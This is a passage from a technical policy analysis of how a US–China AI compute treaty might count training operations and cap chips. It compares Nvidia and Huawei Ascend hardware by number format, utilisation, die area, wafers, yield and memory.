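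A slightly higher loss may not make a model noticeably worse. Nvidia also switched a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Super, to an 8-bit format towards the end of training. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the loss improved but accuracy on practical tasks did not, and Nvidia released the version trained in NVFP4 throughout.

Four-bit training can still fail. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in NVFP4, and training broke down after 300 billion tokens. Keeping the last 15 per cent of the network in BF16 prevented this. At the end of a trillion-token run, the model's loss was less than 1.2 per cent above that of a BF16 version, and a larger mixture-of-experts model came within 0.81 per cent. They also found that they could not reliably rank 4-bit methods until well past 150 billion tokens.

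That finding weakens the evidence from Huawei, whose experiments stopped at 50 billion tokens, long before the point at which the model trained by Agrusa and colleagues failed. Huawei's researchers trained three models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and the final loss with HiF4 was 0.85 to 1.25 per cent higher than with BF16. HiF4 did slightly better than NVFP4 on all three models, but the researchers acknowledge that the difference could be due to chance. HiF4 did need fewer corrective techniques, and the runs show that it is a promising format.

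Huawei's hardware also lags its research. *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (2024) introduced the company's own 8-bit format. Xu said in the roadmap speech that the Ascend 950 would support that format, FP8 and MXFP4, an industry-standard 4-bit format, and that HiF4 would follow on the later Ascend 960. Huawei quotes a 4-bit speed for the 950, but its researchers wrote in 2026 that no Ascend chip yet supported MXFP4 or HiF4 natively. They were working on the older 910B3 and may have written before the 950 reached them. Either way, a Chinese developer that owns 910Cs cannot speed up training with 4-bit arithmetic, and one that buys 950s has much less published experience to draw on than Nvidia's customers.

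Nvidia's speed advantage is smaller than its peak ratings suggest. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* gives the GB300, a successor to the B200, a peak FP4 rate three times its FP8 rate. But if 15 per cent of the operations stay in BF16, a B200 that runs 4-bit operations four times as fast as BF16 ones completes the whole run only 2.8 times as fast as it would entirely in BF16. The extra mixing and rounding also slow the run.

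### What a 4-bit operation is worth

One way to measure the effect of lower precision is to calculate how many extra operations would make up for the higher loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss is roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power of −0.05. If that relationship holds, a developer needs about 8 per cent more operations to offset a 0.4 per cent increase in loss, and about 27 per cent more to offset a 1.2 per cent increase. An operation in a mostly 4-bit run is then worth between 0.79 and 0.92 of an operation in BF16.

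This estimate is rough, and the true discount could be considerably larger. Later scaling laws include a floor below which the loss cannot fall, so recovering each percentage point takes more compute. Even so, bit weighting would count the mixed run at only 0.36 of its operations. That would be fair only if the developer needed 2.8 times as many operations to match BF16, and the published results show no penalty close to that size.

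Most of this evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells chips with fast 4-bit arithmetic and has an interest in showing that it works. In a negotiation, however, the better 4-bit training works, the weaker the American case for counting 4-bit operations at a discount. American negotiators would struggle to argue that these operations are inferior when the leading American supplier has published evidence that they are not.

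Plain counting is therefore the fairest of the three rules for a cap on training runs. It counts slightly too much against developers who train in 4 bits, who are mainly American for now, but they can avoid this by training in BF16 and accepting a longer run. It also removes the incentive to use fewer bits, since a developer close to the limit gets the best model by making each operation as precise as possible. Bit weighting favours the United States for as long as China depends on the 910C. The Ascend 950 would narrow that advantage, because its 4-bit rate is 3.7 times its 16-bit rate.

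### A gap between the run limit and the chip limit

In their draft, Scher and colleagues in effect count every operation in a training run equally, whatever its number format, but they rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is weighted by bit length. When a developer moves to fewer bits, each operation still uses the same amount of the run's allowance. The chips perform up to four times as many operations a second, but their TPP stays the same.

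Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft leaves unmonitored, would take about five years to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations when running in 16-bit formats at 40 per cent utilisation. Seven B200s have a slightly lower total TPP, at 252,000 against 253,184. In FP4 at the same utilisation, the B200s would deliver 7 × 9 petaFLOP/s × 0.4, or about 25 petaFLOP/s, and would reach that threshold in 15 months.

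The draft's memory limit lowers the number of B200s permitted from seven to six, but the version of the treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It has no memory limit and would permit seven. The table gives the time each unmonitored cluster would need to reach the banned level of training compute, again at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Unmonitored cluster | Format | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
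| 16 H100s | BF16 | 5 years |
| 16 H100s | FP8 | 2.5 years |
| 7 B200s (computing limit only) | FP4 | 15 months |
| 6 B200s (both limits) | FP4 | 18 months |
| 10 Ascend 910Cs (both limits) | BF16 | 10.5 years |
| 13 Ascend 950DTs (both limits) | 4-bit | 3.9 years |

Keeping 15 per cent of the operations in BF16 would lengthen the B200 times by almost half, to 22 months for seven chips and a little over two years for six. Both are close to the two years in Scher and colleagues' 8-bit calculation, which they considered "somewhat impractical". The lower limit on post-training, 10^23 operations, is easier to exceed. Six B200s would pass it in 54 days in FP4, or in 78 days with 15 per cent of the operations in BF16. In less than three months, an owner could make a banned modification to a powerful model that is already public, using chips that the treaty does not require anyone to declare.

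The gap also favours the American side. An owner of ten 910Cs would need seven times as long to reach the ban threshold as an owner of six B200s, although the treaty treats both clusters as harmless. The memory limit and the number format together account for the difference.

The number of Nvidia Rubin chips that could go unmonitored depends on which of the chip's speeds inspectors use to calculate its TPP, which the draft does not specify. Using the 16-bit speed would allow three, which could perform 10^24 operations in nine months. Using the 8-bit or 4-bit speed, either of which gives a TPP of 140,000, would allow one, which would need more than two years to perform as many.

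The draft lets its technical body restrict the precision at which chips operate, but only in declared facilities, which don't include these small clusters. Limiting a cluster's highest dense rate in any format, including integer formats, would be a more direct fix. Sixteen H100s reach 31.7 petaFLOP/s in FP8. A limit at that level would permit three B200s or 21 Ascend 910Cs, if the treaty dropped its memory limit. In their fastest formats, the B200s would need 2.9 years to reach the ban's threshold and the 910Cs would need 2.5 years. A single Rubin, at 35 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit precision, would exceed the limit and have to go into a declared facility.

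## Rate chips by peak specification or by delivered throughput

To cap clusters or national stocks, negotiators can rate each chip by the peak throughput on its specification sheet or by the throughput it delivers in a test. Peak throughput is public and easy to add up, but it ignores losses from immature software, slow memory and hardware faults. Delivered throughput reflects those losses, but it varies with the workload, and the chips' owner usually runs the test.

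Under a fixed ceiling, a lower rating per chip lets a state keep more chips. China would therefore gain from a treaty that rated the Ascend 910C as slow, and the United States would gain from one that accepted Huawei's specifications. In public, however, China usually argues that the chip is fast, and the United States that it is slow.

### Where the operations go

Developers usually report model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of peak throughput that goes into operations the model needs:

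MFU = 6 × active parameters × tokens per second ÷ (chips × peak rate per chip)

The 6 comes from the formula for training operations, and repeated calculations don't count. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HyperParallel-FSDP*, give an unusually full account of the losses in one run on Huawei hardware. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 505 billion parameters on 384 Ascend 910Cs and reached an MFU of 19.1 per cent. The chips spent 65.1 per cent of the time computing, 31.4 per cent waiting for communication and 3.5 per cent idle. Of every 100 operations possible at peak, roughly:

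- 31 went unused while chips waited for data from each other
- 4 went unused while chips sat idle
- 40 went unused during computing time, because the chips ran below their peak
- 6 repeated earlier calculations to save memory
- 19 did useful work

The 40 and the 6 are estimates based on the chips having repeated the forward pass for 47 of the model's 51 layers.

So the largest loss occurred inside the chips while they were computing. A processor falls below its peak when memory cannot supply numbers fast enough, when the matrices fit its circuits badly, or when it reaches its power limit, which SemiAnalysis regards as a constant constraint on AI chips. Part of the 40 also comes from the counting method, because MFU leaves out the matrix arithmetic done by the optimiser, which turns corrections into new parameter values.

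Chips come closest to their peak on large matrix multiplications. According to Blablová and Rahman, SemiAnalysis measured 700 to 750 teraFLOP/s on Nvidia's H100, or 71 to 76 per cent of its peak of 989 teraFLOP/s. Zuo and colleagues measured 77 to 83 per cent on one die of Huawei's Ascend 910C, using 8-bit integers. They also tested attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. The Ascend die reached 65.4 per cent of its peak, against 66.7 per cent for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China. The Ascend figures come from Huawei's own tests, but they suggest that a single Ascend die loses no more of its peak than an Nvidia chip does. The case for a discount depends mainly on how the chips perform when software has to coordinate many of them.

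Huawei met several such problems with Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters. Its engineers split the model into stages on different chips, and chips in the later stages sat idle until the first results arrived. According to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), this waiting took up 19 per cent of the time under a conventional schedule and 10 per cent under an improved one. The model's experts also received uneven numbers of tokens, so the other chips had to wait for the busiest ones. Moving experts between chips to even out the load raised MFU by a tenth.

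Long runs also stop and restart. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21 per cent for steady pretraining on Nvidia's B300, and 18 per cent once it includes the slow steps after each restart. Even the lower figure excludes time when nothing was running. Faults can disrupt inference too. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes serving two large models on 16 Ascend 910 devices. Yu had to write twelve patches for the serving software and switch off several speed features to get correct answers, and device faults still occasionally crashed the process.

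### Utilisation in published training runs

Huawei's results have improved quickly. On Pangu Ultra MoE, its engineers raised MFU from 18.9 per cent on about 4,000 chips to 30.0 per cent on about 6,000. The biggest gain came from the host CPUs, which send instructions to the accelerators and had been leaving them short of work. Less than a month later, Huawei had reached 41 per cent on a 10,000-chip cluster, according to Zhao (2025) in *华为揭秘国产算力+国产模型的全流程自主可控训练实践*. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that many of the same changes raised MFU by a relative 35 per cent on a smaller model. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 64 910Cs with two software systems and reached an MFU of 35.65 per cent with one and 48.02 per cent with the other.

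These percentages are hard to compare because developers calculate them differently. The Pangu report gives 39 billion active parameters and 1.46 million tokens a second. By the formula above, each of the 6,000 chips delivered about 57 teraFLOP/s. That is 15 per cent of the 376 teraFLOP/s peak of the Ascend 910B, the chip on which the team modelled its training, and half the MFU that Huawei reports. The formula reduces the earlier result by the same proportion, so the gap probably comes from Huawei's method. Huawei may have counted more kinds of operation, used a lower peak, or both. *Poseidon* (2026) lists three versions of Huawei's Atlas A2 hardware, with peaks of 376, 313 and 280 teraFLOP/s. Sun and colleagues divided by 353 teraFLOP/s per 910C die instead of the 376 implied by the chip's usual rating, which raises MFU by about 6 per cent.

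Absolute rates avoid part of this problem. The 505-billion-parameter run delivered 67.4 teraFLOP/s per die, or 135 per chip, so 300,000 Ascend chips at that rate would deliver 40 exaFLOP/s. The Beam report divides by 2,250 teraFLOP/s, the same peak as a B200's, so at 21 per cent utilisation the Nvidia fleet would deliver 47 exaFLOP/s. The Ascend fleet would therefore do 86 per cent as much work. If it could reach the 30 per cent utilisation that Huawei reports for Pangu Ultra MoE, it would deliver 68 exaFLOP/s, well above the Nvidia fleet.

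Two runs of different models by different teams are not enough to determine the size of a discount. Developers also tend to publish the runs that went well. Blablová and Rahman, writing in mid-2025, noted that Huawei's disclosed training runs had used only several thousand chips, far fewer than frontier runs, and that utilisation in large Ascend clusters had historically been poor. Losses at the scale of the reference fleets could be greater than any of these figures imply.

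### What DeepSeek's 60 per cent figure measures

The best-known comparison of the two companies' chips puts a 910C at 60 per cent of an H100's performance. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* attributes the figure to DeepSeek researchers and applies it to inference. The evidence behind it is hard to find. The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* traces it to an article on a WeChat account called AGIHunt, and xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* says the DeepSeek reports have since been deleted.

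Yuchen Jin gave the same figure in a post on X, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs*. Jin credited it to developers' experience with inference and added that hand-written code gave better results. The quote doesn't specify a model, number format or batch size. Tom's Hardware calls Jin an AI industry figure in that article and "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin" in the other, so it is unclear whether the post and the reported DeepSeek tests are independent.

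Where these accounts specify a task, it is inference. McGuire nevertheless uses the 60 per cent figure to argue that Nvidia's H200 is far better for training than any chip available in China. He also restates the figure as the H100 being 60 per cent better, but if a 910C delivers 60 per cent of an H100's performance, the H100 is 67 per cent better.

The figure converts to FLOP/s in two ways, depending on which H100 rate one starts from:

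- From the H100's peak: 0.6 × 989 = 593 teraFLOP/s, or 79 per cent of the 910C's own peak
- From its measured matrix throughput: 0.6 × 700 to 750 = 420 to 450 teraFLOP/s, or 56 to 60 per cent of the 910C's peak

Blablová and Rahman use the H100's peak. Their figure of 593 works as a treaty credit because it counts a 910C as 0.6 of an H100 that is itself rated at peak. But it overstates what a 910C delivers, since an H100 does not reach its own peak. The lower range is closer, assuming inference slows both chips as much as matrix multiplication does.

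The table shows what each rating would mean for China under a ceiling of 225 exaFLOP/s, the peak of the Nvidia fleet.

| Basis for rating the 910C | Rating (teraFLOP/s) | Ascend fleet (exaFLOP/s) | 910Cs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own peak | 752 | 226 | 299,000 |
| 60% of the H100's peak | 593 | 178 | 379,000 |
| 60% of the H100's measured throughput | 420–450 | 126–135 | 500,000–536,000 |

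The bottom row is misleading because it rates Ascend chips by delivered throughput while the ceiling still rates Nvidia chips by peak. If a B200 loses the same share of its peak as an H100, the Nvidia fleet delivers 159 to 171 exaFLOP/s and the Ascend fleet delivers 79 per cent as much, the same percentage as in the middle row. The DeepSeek figure therefore supports a discount of about a fifth. A negotiator who compared Ascend's delivered throughput with Nvidia's peak would mistakenly give China at least 120,000 extra chips.

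Other inference tests give very different results. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 910Cs and compared their speed with published figures for the H100. The 910C was about 90 per cent as fast, processing 5,655 tokens a second in prefill against the H100's 6,288 and producing 1,943 in decode against 2,172. Better software probably explains much of the improvement from 60 to 90 per cent. Multiplying the H100's peak by 0.9 gives 890 teraFLOP/s, which is more than the 910C's own peak, so a ratio of token rates does not measure arithmetic speed.

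Delivered throughput also depends on how quickly each user needs tokens. When Zuo and colleagues tightened the time limit from 50 to 15 milliseconds per token, a 910C's output fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis compared the H100 with the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, on the same DeepSeek model. Each Blackwell chip produced 11 times as many tokens as an H100 when every user received 54 tokens a second, and 25 times as many at 77 tokens a second. The Blackwell chip's 16-bit peak is only about two and a half times the H100's.

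The same kind of chip can need two ratings, depending on the system it runs in. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reports 4,130 tokens a second per chip in a GB200 NVL72 rack and 941 in an eight-chip B200 server, at the same response speed. Most of the difference comes from the links between the chips.

### Scoring badly on purpose

A rating based on delivered throughput would give each state a reason to do badly in the test. Suppose the treaty rated the 910C by its MFU in training a 7-billion-parameter model. Without falsifying anything, China could submit the slower of the two software systems that Sun and colleagues compared. Its Ascend fleet would count as 26 per cent smaller than with the faster system, so China could increase it from 300,000 chips to 404,000 under the same ceiling. It could then install the faster software and gain 35 per cent more throughput from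 every chip.

Inspectors would struggle to prove bad faith. The slower system was a version of Megatron, an established training framework, so using it in a test would not look unusual. Even a very low score would not be proof, because Sun and colleagues reached only 19.1 per cent on their largest model when they were trying to show what their software could do.

The choice of test model leaves even more room for manipulation. *TurboGR* (2026) reports that training recommendation models on the Ascend 910B1 achieved an MFU of 0.43 per cent for a tiny model and 39.34 per cent for a large one, a 91-fold difference. A treaty could prevent this manipulation by fixing the test model, but the rating would then be accurate only for work that resembles the test.

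Neutral testers would remove some of the opportunity to understate a chip's throughput. In its announcement of the InferenceMAX benchmark, SemiAnalysis said it designed the test to favour no vendor and to track software improvements. The first version covered chips from Nvidia and AMD. A treaty body could run a similar test on Ascend chips with public software, but a state could keep its best software secret. American developers would have the same incentive to hide software improvements for Nvidia chips.

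Even a score from an honest test would go out of date. If the treaty had rated Ascend chips when Huawei was reporting an MFU of 30 per cent, the increase to 41 per cent would have put their throughput more than a third above the rating within a month. Frequent retesting would help, but each retest would give the state being tested another opportunity to underperform deliberately.

### Who should bear the error

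China could still reasonably complain about peak ratings. If the 60 per cent figure is right, peak ratings would count against the Ascend fleet 48 exaFLOP/s that it cannot use as well as the Nvidia fleet uses its own capacity. Peak ratings can also mislead when comparing American companies' chips. AMD's MI300X has a 16-bit peak of 1,307 teraFLOP/s, a third above the H100's, which on paper should have given it a large advantage. After five months of testing, Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) concluded in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* that the MI300X's specifications did not represent its real-world performance.

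The United States would reply that a peak rating counts capacity a state may later learn to use. Software can improve after the treaty enters into force, without any new chips for inspectors to find. A discount for low delivered throughput would then let China exceed the intended limit while remaining in compliance. Software cannot push a chip past its true peak in a given number format, so a total based on peak ratings remains an upper limit on what the chips can deliver.

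This reply is convincing for losses caused by software but weaker for losses with a physical cause. *Pangu Ultra MoE* notes that Ascend chips have high computing power relative to their memory and communication bandwidth. Engineers can hide some of the resulting delays, but they cannot add bandwidth to a finished chip. The remaining shortfall may be permanent, and a fair treaty would allow for it. Memory and interconnect specifications are a better basis for this allowance than a benchmark, because a state cannot lower them by running poor software.

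Peak ratings are the safer choice for a cap on clusters or national stocks. They are somewhat unfair to China at present, but there is little evidence for a large discount, and a test that rewards poor results would be very hard to police. If China insisted on compensation, the United States could offer it a higher ceiling instead of a lower rating per chip. Ceilings of 225 exaFLOP/s for the United States and 285 for China, both at peak, would allow the same 379,000 Ascend 910Cs as the 0.6 rating, and neither side would gain from a poor test result. The treaty would have to reserve the extra 60 exaFLOP/s for Chinese-made chips, or China could fill it with about 60,000 Nvidia H200s, which already have mature software.

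## Count chips, die area and wafers

Chips, die area and wafers are physical quantities, so two governments can count or measure them without first agreeing on a benchmark. However, all three units favour the country with the better chip factories. The reference fleets have nearly equal peak throughput, but the Ascend fleet uses 2.5 times as much silicon area, three times as many chips and more than three times as many wafers as the Nvidia fleet.

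### What counts as one chip

Anyone who can look inside a server can check a chip count without instruments. But a B200 and a 910C each count as one chip, although the B200 is three times as fast. Counting dies instead would not fix this, since each package has two.

The H100 has one die and the B200 has two. Nvidia's launch text for the B200's generation, which SemiWiki reproduces, calls the two dies "a single, unified GPU". The American company Cerebras makes each of its processors from most of a wafer. Each has about 46,000 square millimetres of silicon, as much as 29 B200s, but a cap on packages would count it as one chip.

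Packages are also growing. TSMC plans to make packages 5.5 times the size of the largest printable die in 2026 and 14 times in 2028, according to Epoch AI. Huawei aims to make its chips four times as fast by 2028, and Epoch AI expects most of that gain to come from larger dies or more dies per package. A cap on the number of chips would give both companies another reason to build larger chips.

A cap on dies or on area has to specify which silicon it covers. According to Tom's Hardware, the first Ascend 910 package held a compute die, an input-output die, four memory stacks and two dummy dies that only evened out the package. The chip teardown firm TechInsights lists 456 square millimetres for the compute die and 168 for the input-output die. Counting both gives an area 37 per cent larger than counting the compute die alone. The choice also affects Nvidia, which moved input and output onto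 separate dies for Rubin, freeing space for arithmetic on the main dies.

### The silicon in the two fleets

Nvidia has not published the size of a B200 die, but the possible range is narrow. Readly (2024) puts the largest die that can be printed at about 858 square millimetres and the H100's die at 814. TechInsights' *Blackwell Sets New AI Performance Bar* says each of the B200's two dies is the size of the H100's, and Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* puts each at about 800. The B200's total die area is therefore about 1,600 square millimetres and cannot be much above 1,700. Epoch AI estimates 665 square millimetres per die for the 910C, or 1,330 for its two dies.

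| | Process | Compute die area (mm²) | 16-bit peak (teraFLOP/s) | TeraFLOP/s per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | TSMC 7 nm | 826 | 312 | 0.38 |
| Nvidia H100 | TSMC 4N | 814 | 989 | 1.21 |
| Nvidia B200 | TSMC 4NP | about 1,600 | 2,250 | 1.41 |
| Ascend 910C | TSMC or SMIC 7 nm class | about 1,330 | 752 | 0.57 |
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | SMIC N+3 | about 800 | 425 | 0.53 |

The Nvidia fleet has 160 square metres of silicon and the Ascend fleet has 399. If a treaty allowed each side 160 square metres, the United States could keep all 100,000 B200s and their 225 exaFLOP/s. China could keep about 120,000 of its 300,000 chips, with 90 exaFLOP/s. A limit of 100,000 chips each would be slightly worse for China, leaving it with 75 exaFLOP/s.

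Newer nodes fit more arithmetic circuits into each square millimetre, and their smaller transistors use less energy, so more of them can run at high speed before the chip overheats. SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory cut up a Huawei phone processor to measure SMIC's N+3 process, which has 113 million transistors per square millimetre (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026). By its measurements, the basic circuit cells of the previous process, N+2, were about 22 per cent larger, which implies roughly 93 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, which includes the B200's process, has about 138 million.

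The B200's process is about 1.5 times as dense as N+2, but the chip does 2.5 times as much arithmetic per square millimetre as the 910C. The remaining factor of about 1.7 must come from circuit design, clock speed and power. A cap on transistors would correct for density but would still favour the United States.

The table also shows how much design matters at a given node. The 910C does 50 per cent more 16-bit arithmetic per square millimetre than the A100, which is in the same 7-nanometre class. The Ascend 950 uses a denser process than the 910C but does slightly less per square millimetre. Epoch AI notes that Huawei used some of the chip's area to make it easier to program, and the versions on sale are slower than the one Huawei announced.

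An area cap would become less fair as American chips improved. Rubin has two main dies, which can total no more than about 1,716 square millimetres, so it does at least 2.3 teraFLOP/s per square millimetre. If the separate input-output dies didn't count towards the cap, the United States could replace its B200s with Rubins and raise its throughput from 225 to at least 373 exaFLOP/s within the same 160 square metres. China would gain no 16-bit throughput by replacing its 910Cs with the 950s now on sale.

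Negotiators could give China a larger ceiling, 399 square metres against 160, but would again have to reserve the extra area for Chinese-made chips. Without that condition, China could fill the 399 square metres with about 490,000 H200s, which use the H100's die, and reach a peak of 485 exaFLOP/s.

A treaty that measures die area needs a separate rule for stacked chips. Huawei plans to bond layers of logic into stacks, and it measures density against the package area that a stack covers. The STEEL Team and colleagues point out that a stack measured this way can look very dense even if each layer is made on an old process. A treaty that used the same measure would count two layers as one. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's stacked Feynman chips in 2028 and the first stacked Ascend in 2030, so Nvidia would probably benefit first. Adding up the area of every active layer would avoid this undercount.

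### From a wafer to working dies

Factories print dies on wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. The dies are rectangular, so some at the edge are incomplete. A common approximation for the number of whole dies is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the losses at the edge. The formula gives about 80 dies per wafer for the 910C and 64 for the B200.

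Some of those dies will have defects. The yield is the share that work, and it falls quickly as dies get larger. If defects land at random with an average density of D per square millimetre, then:

yield = e^(−A × D)

In Epoch AI's example, a defect density that leaves 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone processors working would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies intact. At the same density, the formula gives 18 per cent for the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies and 35 per cent for the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. A wafer would then supply about 14 good 910C dies or 50 good Ascend 950 dies, and the Ascend 950 dies would have more than twice the total working area. Real yields can be higher, because manufacturers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die.

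Estimates of SMIC's yield vary, but all are low. Blablová and Rahman reported under 50 per cent in 2025, compared with 90 per cent for TSMC on the same 7-nanometre class of process. The bank Mizuho estimated the 910C's yield at around 30 per cent in May 2025, according to TechNode (2025). Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports that Morgan Stanley expected a 30 per cent yield for SMIC's AI chips by the end of that year. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg figure of roughly 20 per cent for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer.

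The estimates may differ partly because some count working dies and others count working packages. If 55 per cent of dies work and a manufacturer joins them in pairs without testing them first, only 30 per cent of packages will have two working dies. Manufacturers normally do test first, but a treaty that relied on yield would still need to define it as per die or per package.

The treaty would also have to define a working die. Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that only a fraction of Ascend 950 dies meet the intended specification, so Huawei sells versions with different numbers of cores. They give no percentage. It would be risky to assume that yields have risen much since 2025, because the Ascend 950 uses the newer N+3 process and TrendForce considered N+2 the most stable and highest-yielding advanced process in China.

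The two caps would give Huawei opposite incentives for dies with some cores switched off. An area cap counts a die with a quarter of its cores off the same as a perfect one, so Huawei would do better to scrap the weak dies and use its allowance for good ones. Under a wafer cap, scrapping a die would not free any of the allowance, so Huawei would want to salvage as many as it could.

### What a wafer cap would add

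Making the 200,000 dies in the Nvidia fleet would take about 3,470 wafers at a yield of 90 per cent. The 600,000 dies in the Ascend fleet would take 15,000 wafers at 50 per cent and 25,000 at 30 per cent. Each cap in the table equals the size of the Nvidia fleet, so the American side keeps 225 exaFLOP/s under every cap.

| Cap on each side | 910Cs China could have | Their peak (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
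| 225 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits | 299,000 | 225 |
| 160 square metres of compute dies | 120,000 | 90 |
| 100,000 chips | 100,000 | 75 |
| 3,470 wafers, SMIC yield of 50% | 69,000 | 52 |
| 3,470 wafers, SMIC yield of 30% | 42,000 | 31 |

A 90 per cent yield for TSMC may be too high for dies as large as the B200's. At 70 per cent, the Nvidia fleet would need about 4,460 wafers, and a cap at that number would allow China 67 exaFLOP/s if SMIC's yield was 50 per cent. A wafer cap would still be the worst of the four for China, because it counts the dies that fail as well as those that work.

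A limit on wafers would also be the easiest to stay within while making more chips. If SMIC raised its yield from 30 to 50 per cent, China could make two-thirds more chips from the same number of wafers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes yield as a way to increase Ascend production without giving it a larger share of SMIC's capacity. Manufacturers treat their yields as trade secrets, so the United States might not notice the improvement until the extra chips appeared in data centres.

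Inspectors would have far fewer buildings to visit if they counted wafers instead of chips, but they would have to tell accelerator wafers from phone wafers, because the same SMIC production lines make both. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, so the whole Ascend fleet would take between one and two weeks of its capacity. Misreporting a small share of wafers as phone wafers could therefore hide a lot of accelerators. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes a shortage of that capacity, so the other customers are real and inspectors would have to check their orders too. The number of factories is also rising, because Huawei is building its own and SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, according to the STEEL Team and colleagues.

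TSMC makes chips for the American company Nvidia and does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan. A cap on wafers processed in each country would therefore miss most of Nvidia's production. The treaty would have to count wafers against the company that ordered them, and Taiwan would have to let inspectors in or at least share its records.

### Dies already in stock

A cap on new wafers does not count anything made before the treaty takes effect, which can be a large amount. Huawei, for example, used intermediaries to illicitly obtain a stock of Ascend dies from TSMC, which Patel and colleagues put at more than 2.9 million. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which American officials put the stock at more than two million. At two dies per 910C,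 the stock was enough for 1 million to 1.45 million chips, or three to five Ascend reference fleets.

TSMC had finished those wafers before Huawei assembled the chips. If a treaty signed in between had counted only new wafers, it would have missed all of those chips. Huawei has probably now used up the TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by mid-2026, and Epoch AI models it as spent by the end of the year. A cap on new wafers would also not cover the working accelerators that now contain those dies.

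Huawei could build up another stock, of unused processor dies, because it has been shorter of memory than of dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had the memory to complete. A cap on new wafers would not cover any leftover dies, and a cap on finished chips would not cover them until Huawei packaged them.

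A treaty could require each side to declare its loose dies and uncut wafers at the start and count them at full area. Checking the declarations would be hard because dies are small. A wafer is about three-quarters of a millimetre thick, so all 600,000 dies in the Ascend fleet would fill about a third of a cubic metre, without their packing.

Leaving existing silicon uncounted would not necessarily benefit China most. Even 1.45 million 910Cs are equivalent to only 1.1 million H100s, while Nvidia's estimated production for 2026 alone is 23 million H100-equivalents. China would therefore have good reason to reject a cap that applied only to future wafers, even if Huawei had a large stockpile.

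### What area can still do

Area is unfair, but it is the most dependable of these measurements. Every copy of a design has the same dimensions, so an inspector can measure a chip model's area from one sample. Private firms already do harder work without the manufacturer's help. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and concluded that TSMC had made the dies. The STEEL Team and colleagues measured features a few nanometres wide, whereas a treaty would need only the length and width of a die. The sample would not reveal how many copies existed, so inspectors would still have to count chips.

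Die area also avoids the argument about number formats. A B200 has the same 1,600 square millimetres whether it works in 16 bits or 4, and no software update can change that. But the unfairness grows at low precision. In their fastest formats, the B200 does about 5.6 trillion operations a second per square millimetre and the 910C about 1.1, which widens the American lead from 2.5 times at 16 bits to five times.

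These properties make area better suited to checking another unit than to serving as the cap. Suppose a state declared a new chip with 1,600 square millimetres of compute dies, made on the B200's process, and rated it at 500 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits. The chip would deliver 0.31 teraFLOP/s per square millimetre, less than Nvidia achieved with the A100 on an older node in 2020. The low figure might have an innocent explanation, such as a design that gives most of its area to on-chip memory, but inspectors would know to ask for one before accepting the rating.

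## Limit memory capacity and bandwidth

A treaty could also cap accelerator memory, either by capacity (gigabytes) or by bandwidth (terabytes per second). When a model generates text, its chips often spend longer fetching numbers from memory than calculating with them. A memory cap would restrict China first, because the Ascend fleet has twice the memory capacity of the Nvidia fleet and 20 per cent more bandwidth, while the two are equal in peak arithmetic.

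### The balance between arithmetic and memory

Two ratios, which *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) defines, determine whether a task waits for memory or for arithmetic. A task's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads from memory. A chip's machine balance is its peak throughput divided by its memory bandwidth. At 16 bits:

- B200: 2,250 trillion FLOP/s ÷ 8 trillion bytes/s = 281 operations per byte
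- Ascend 910C: 752 trillion FLOP/s ÷ 3.2 trillion bytes/s = 235 operations per byte

When a task's intensity is below the chip's balance, the arithmetic circuits sit idle while they wait for data. When it is above the balance, memory supplies data fast enough, and the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast the task runs.

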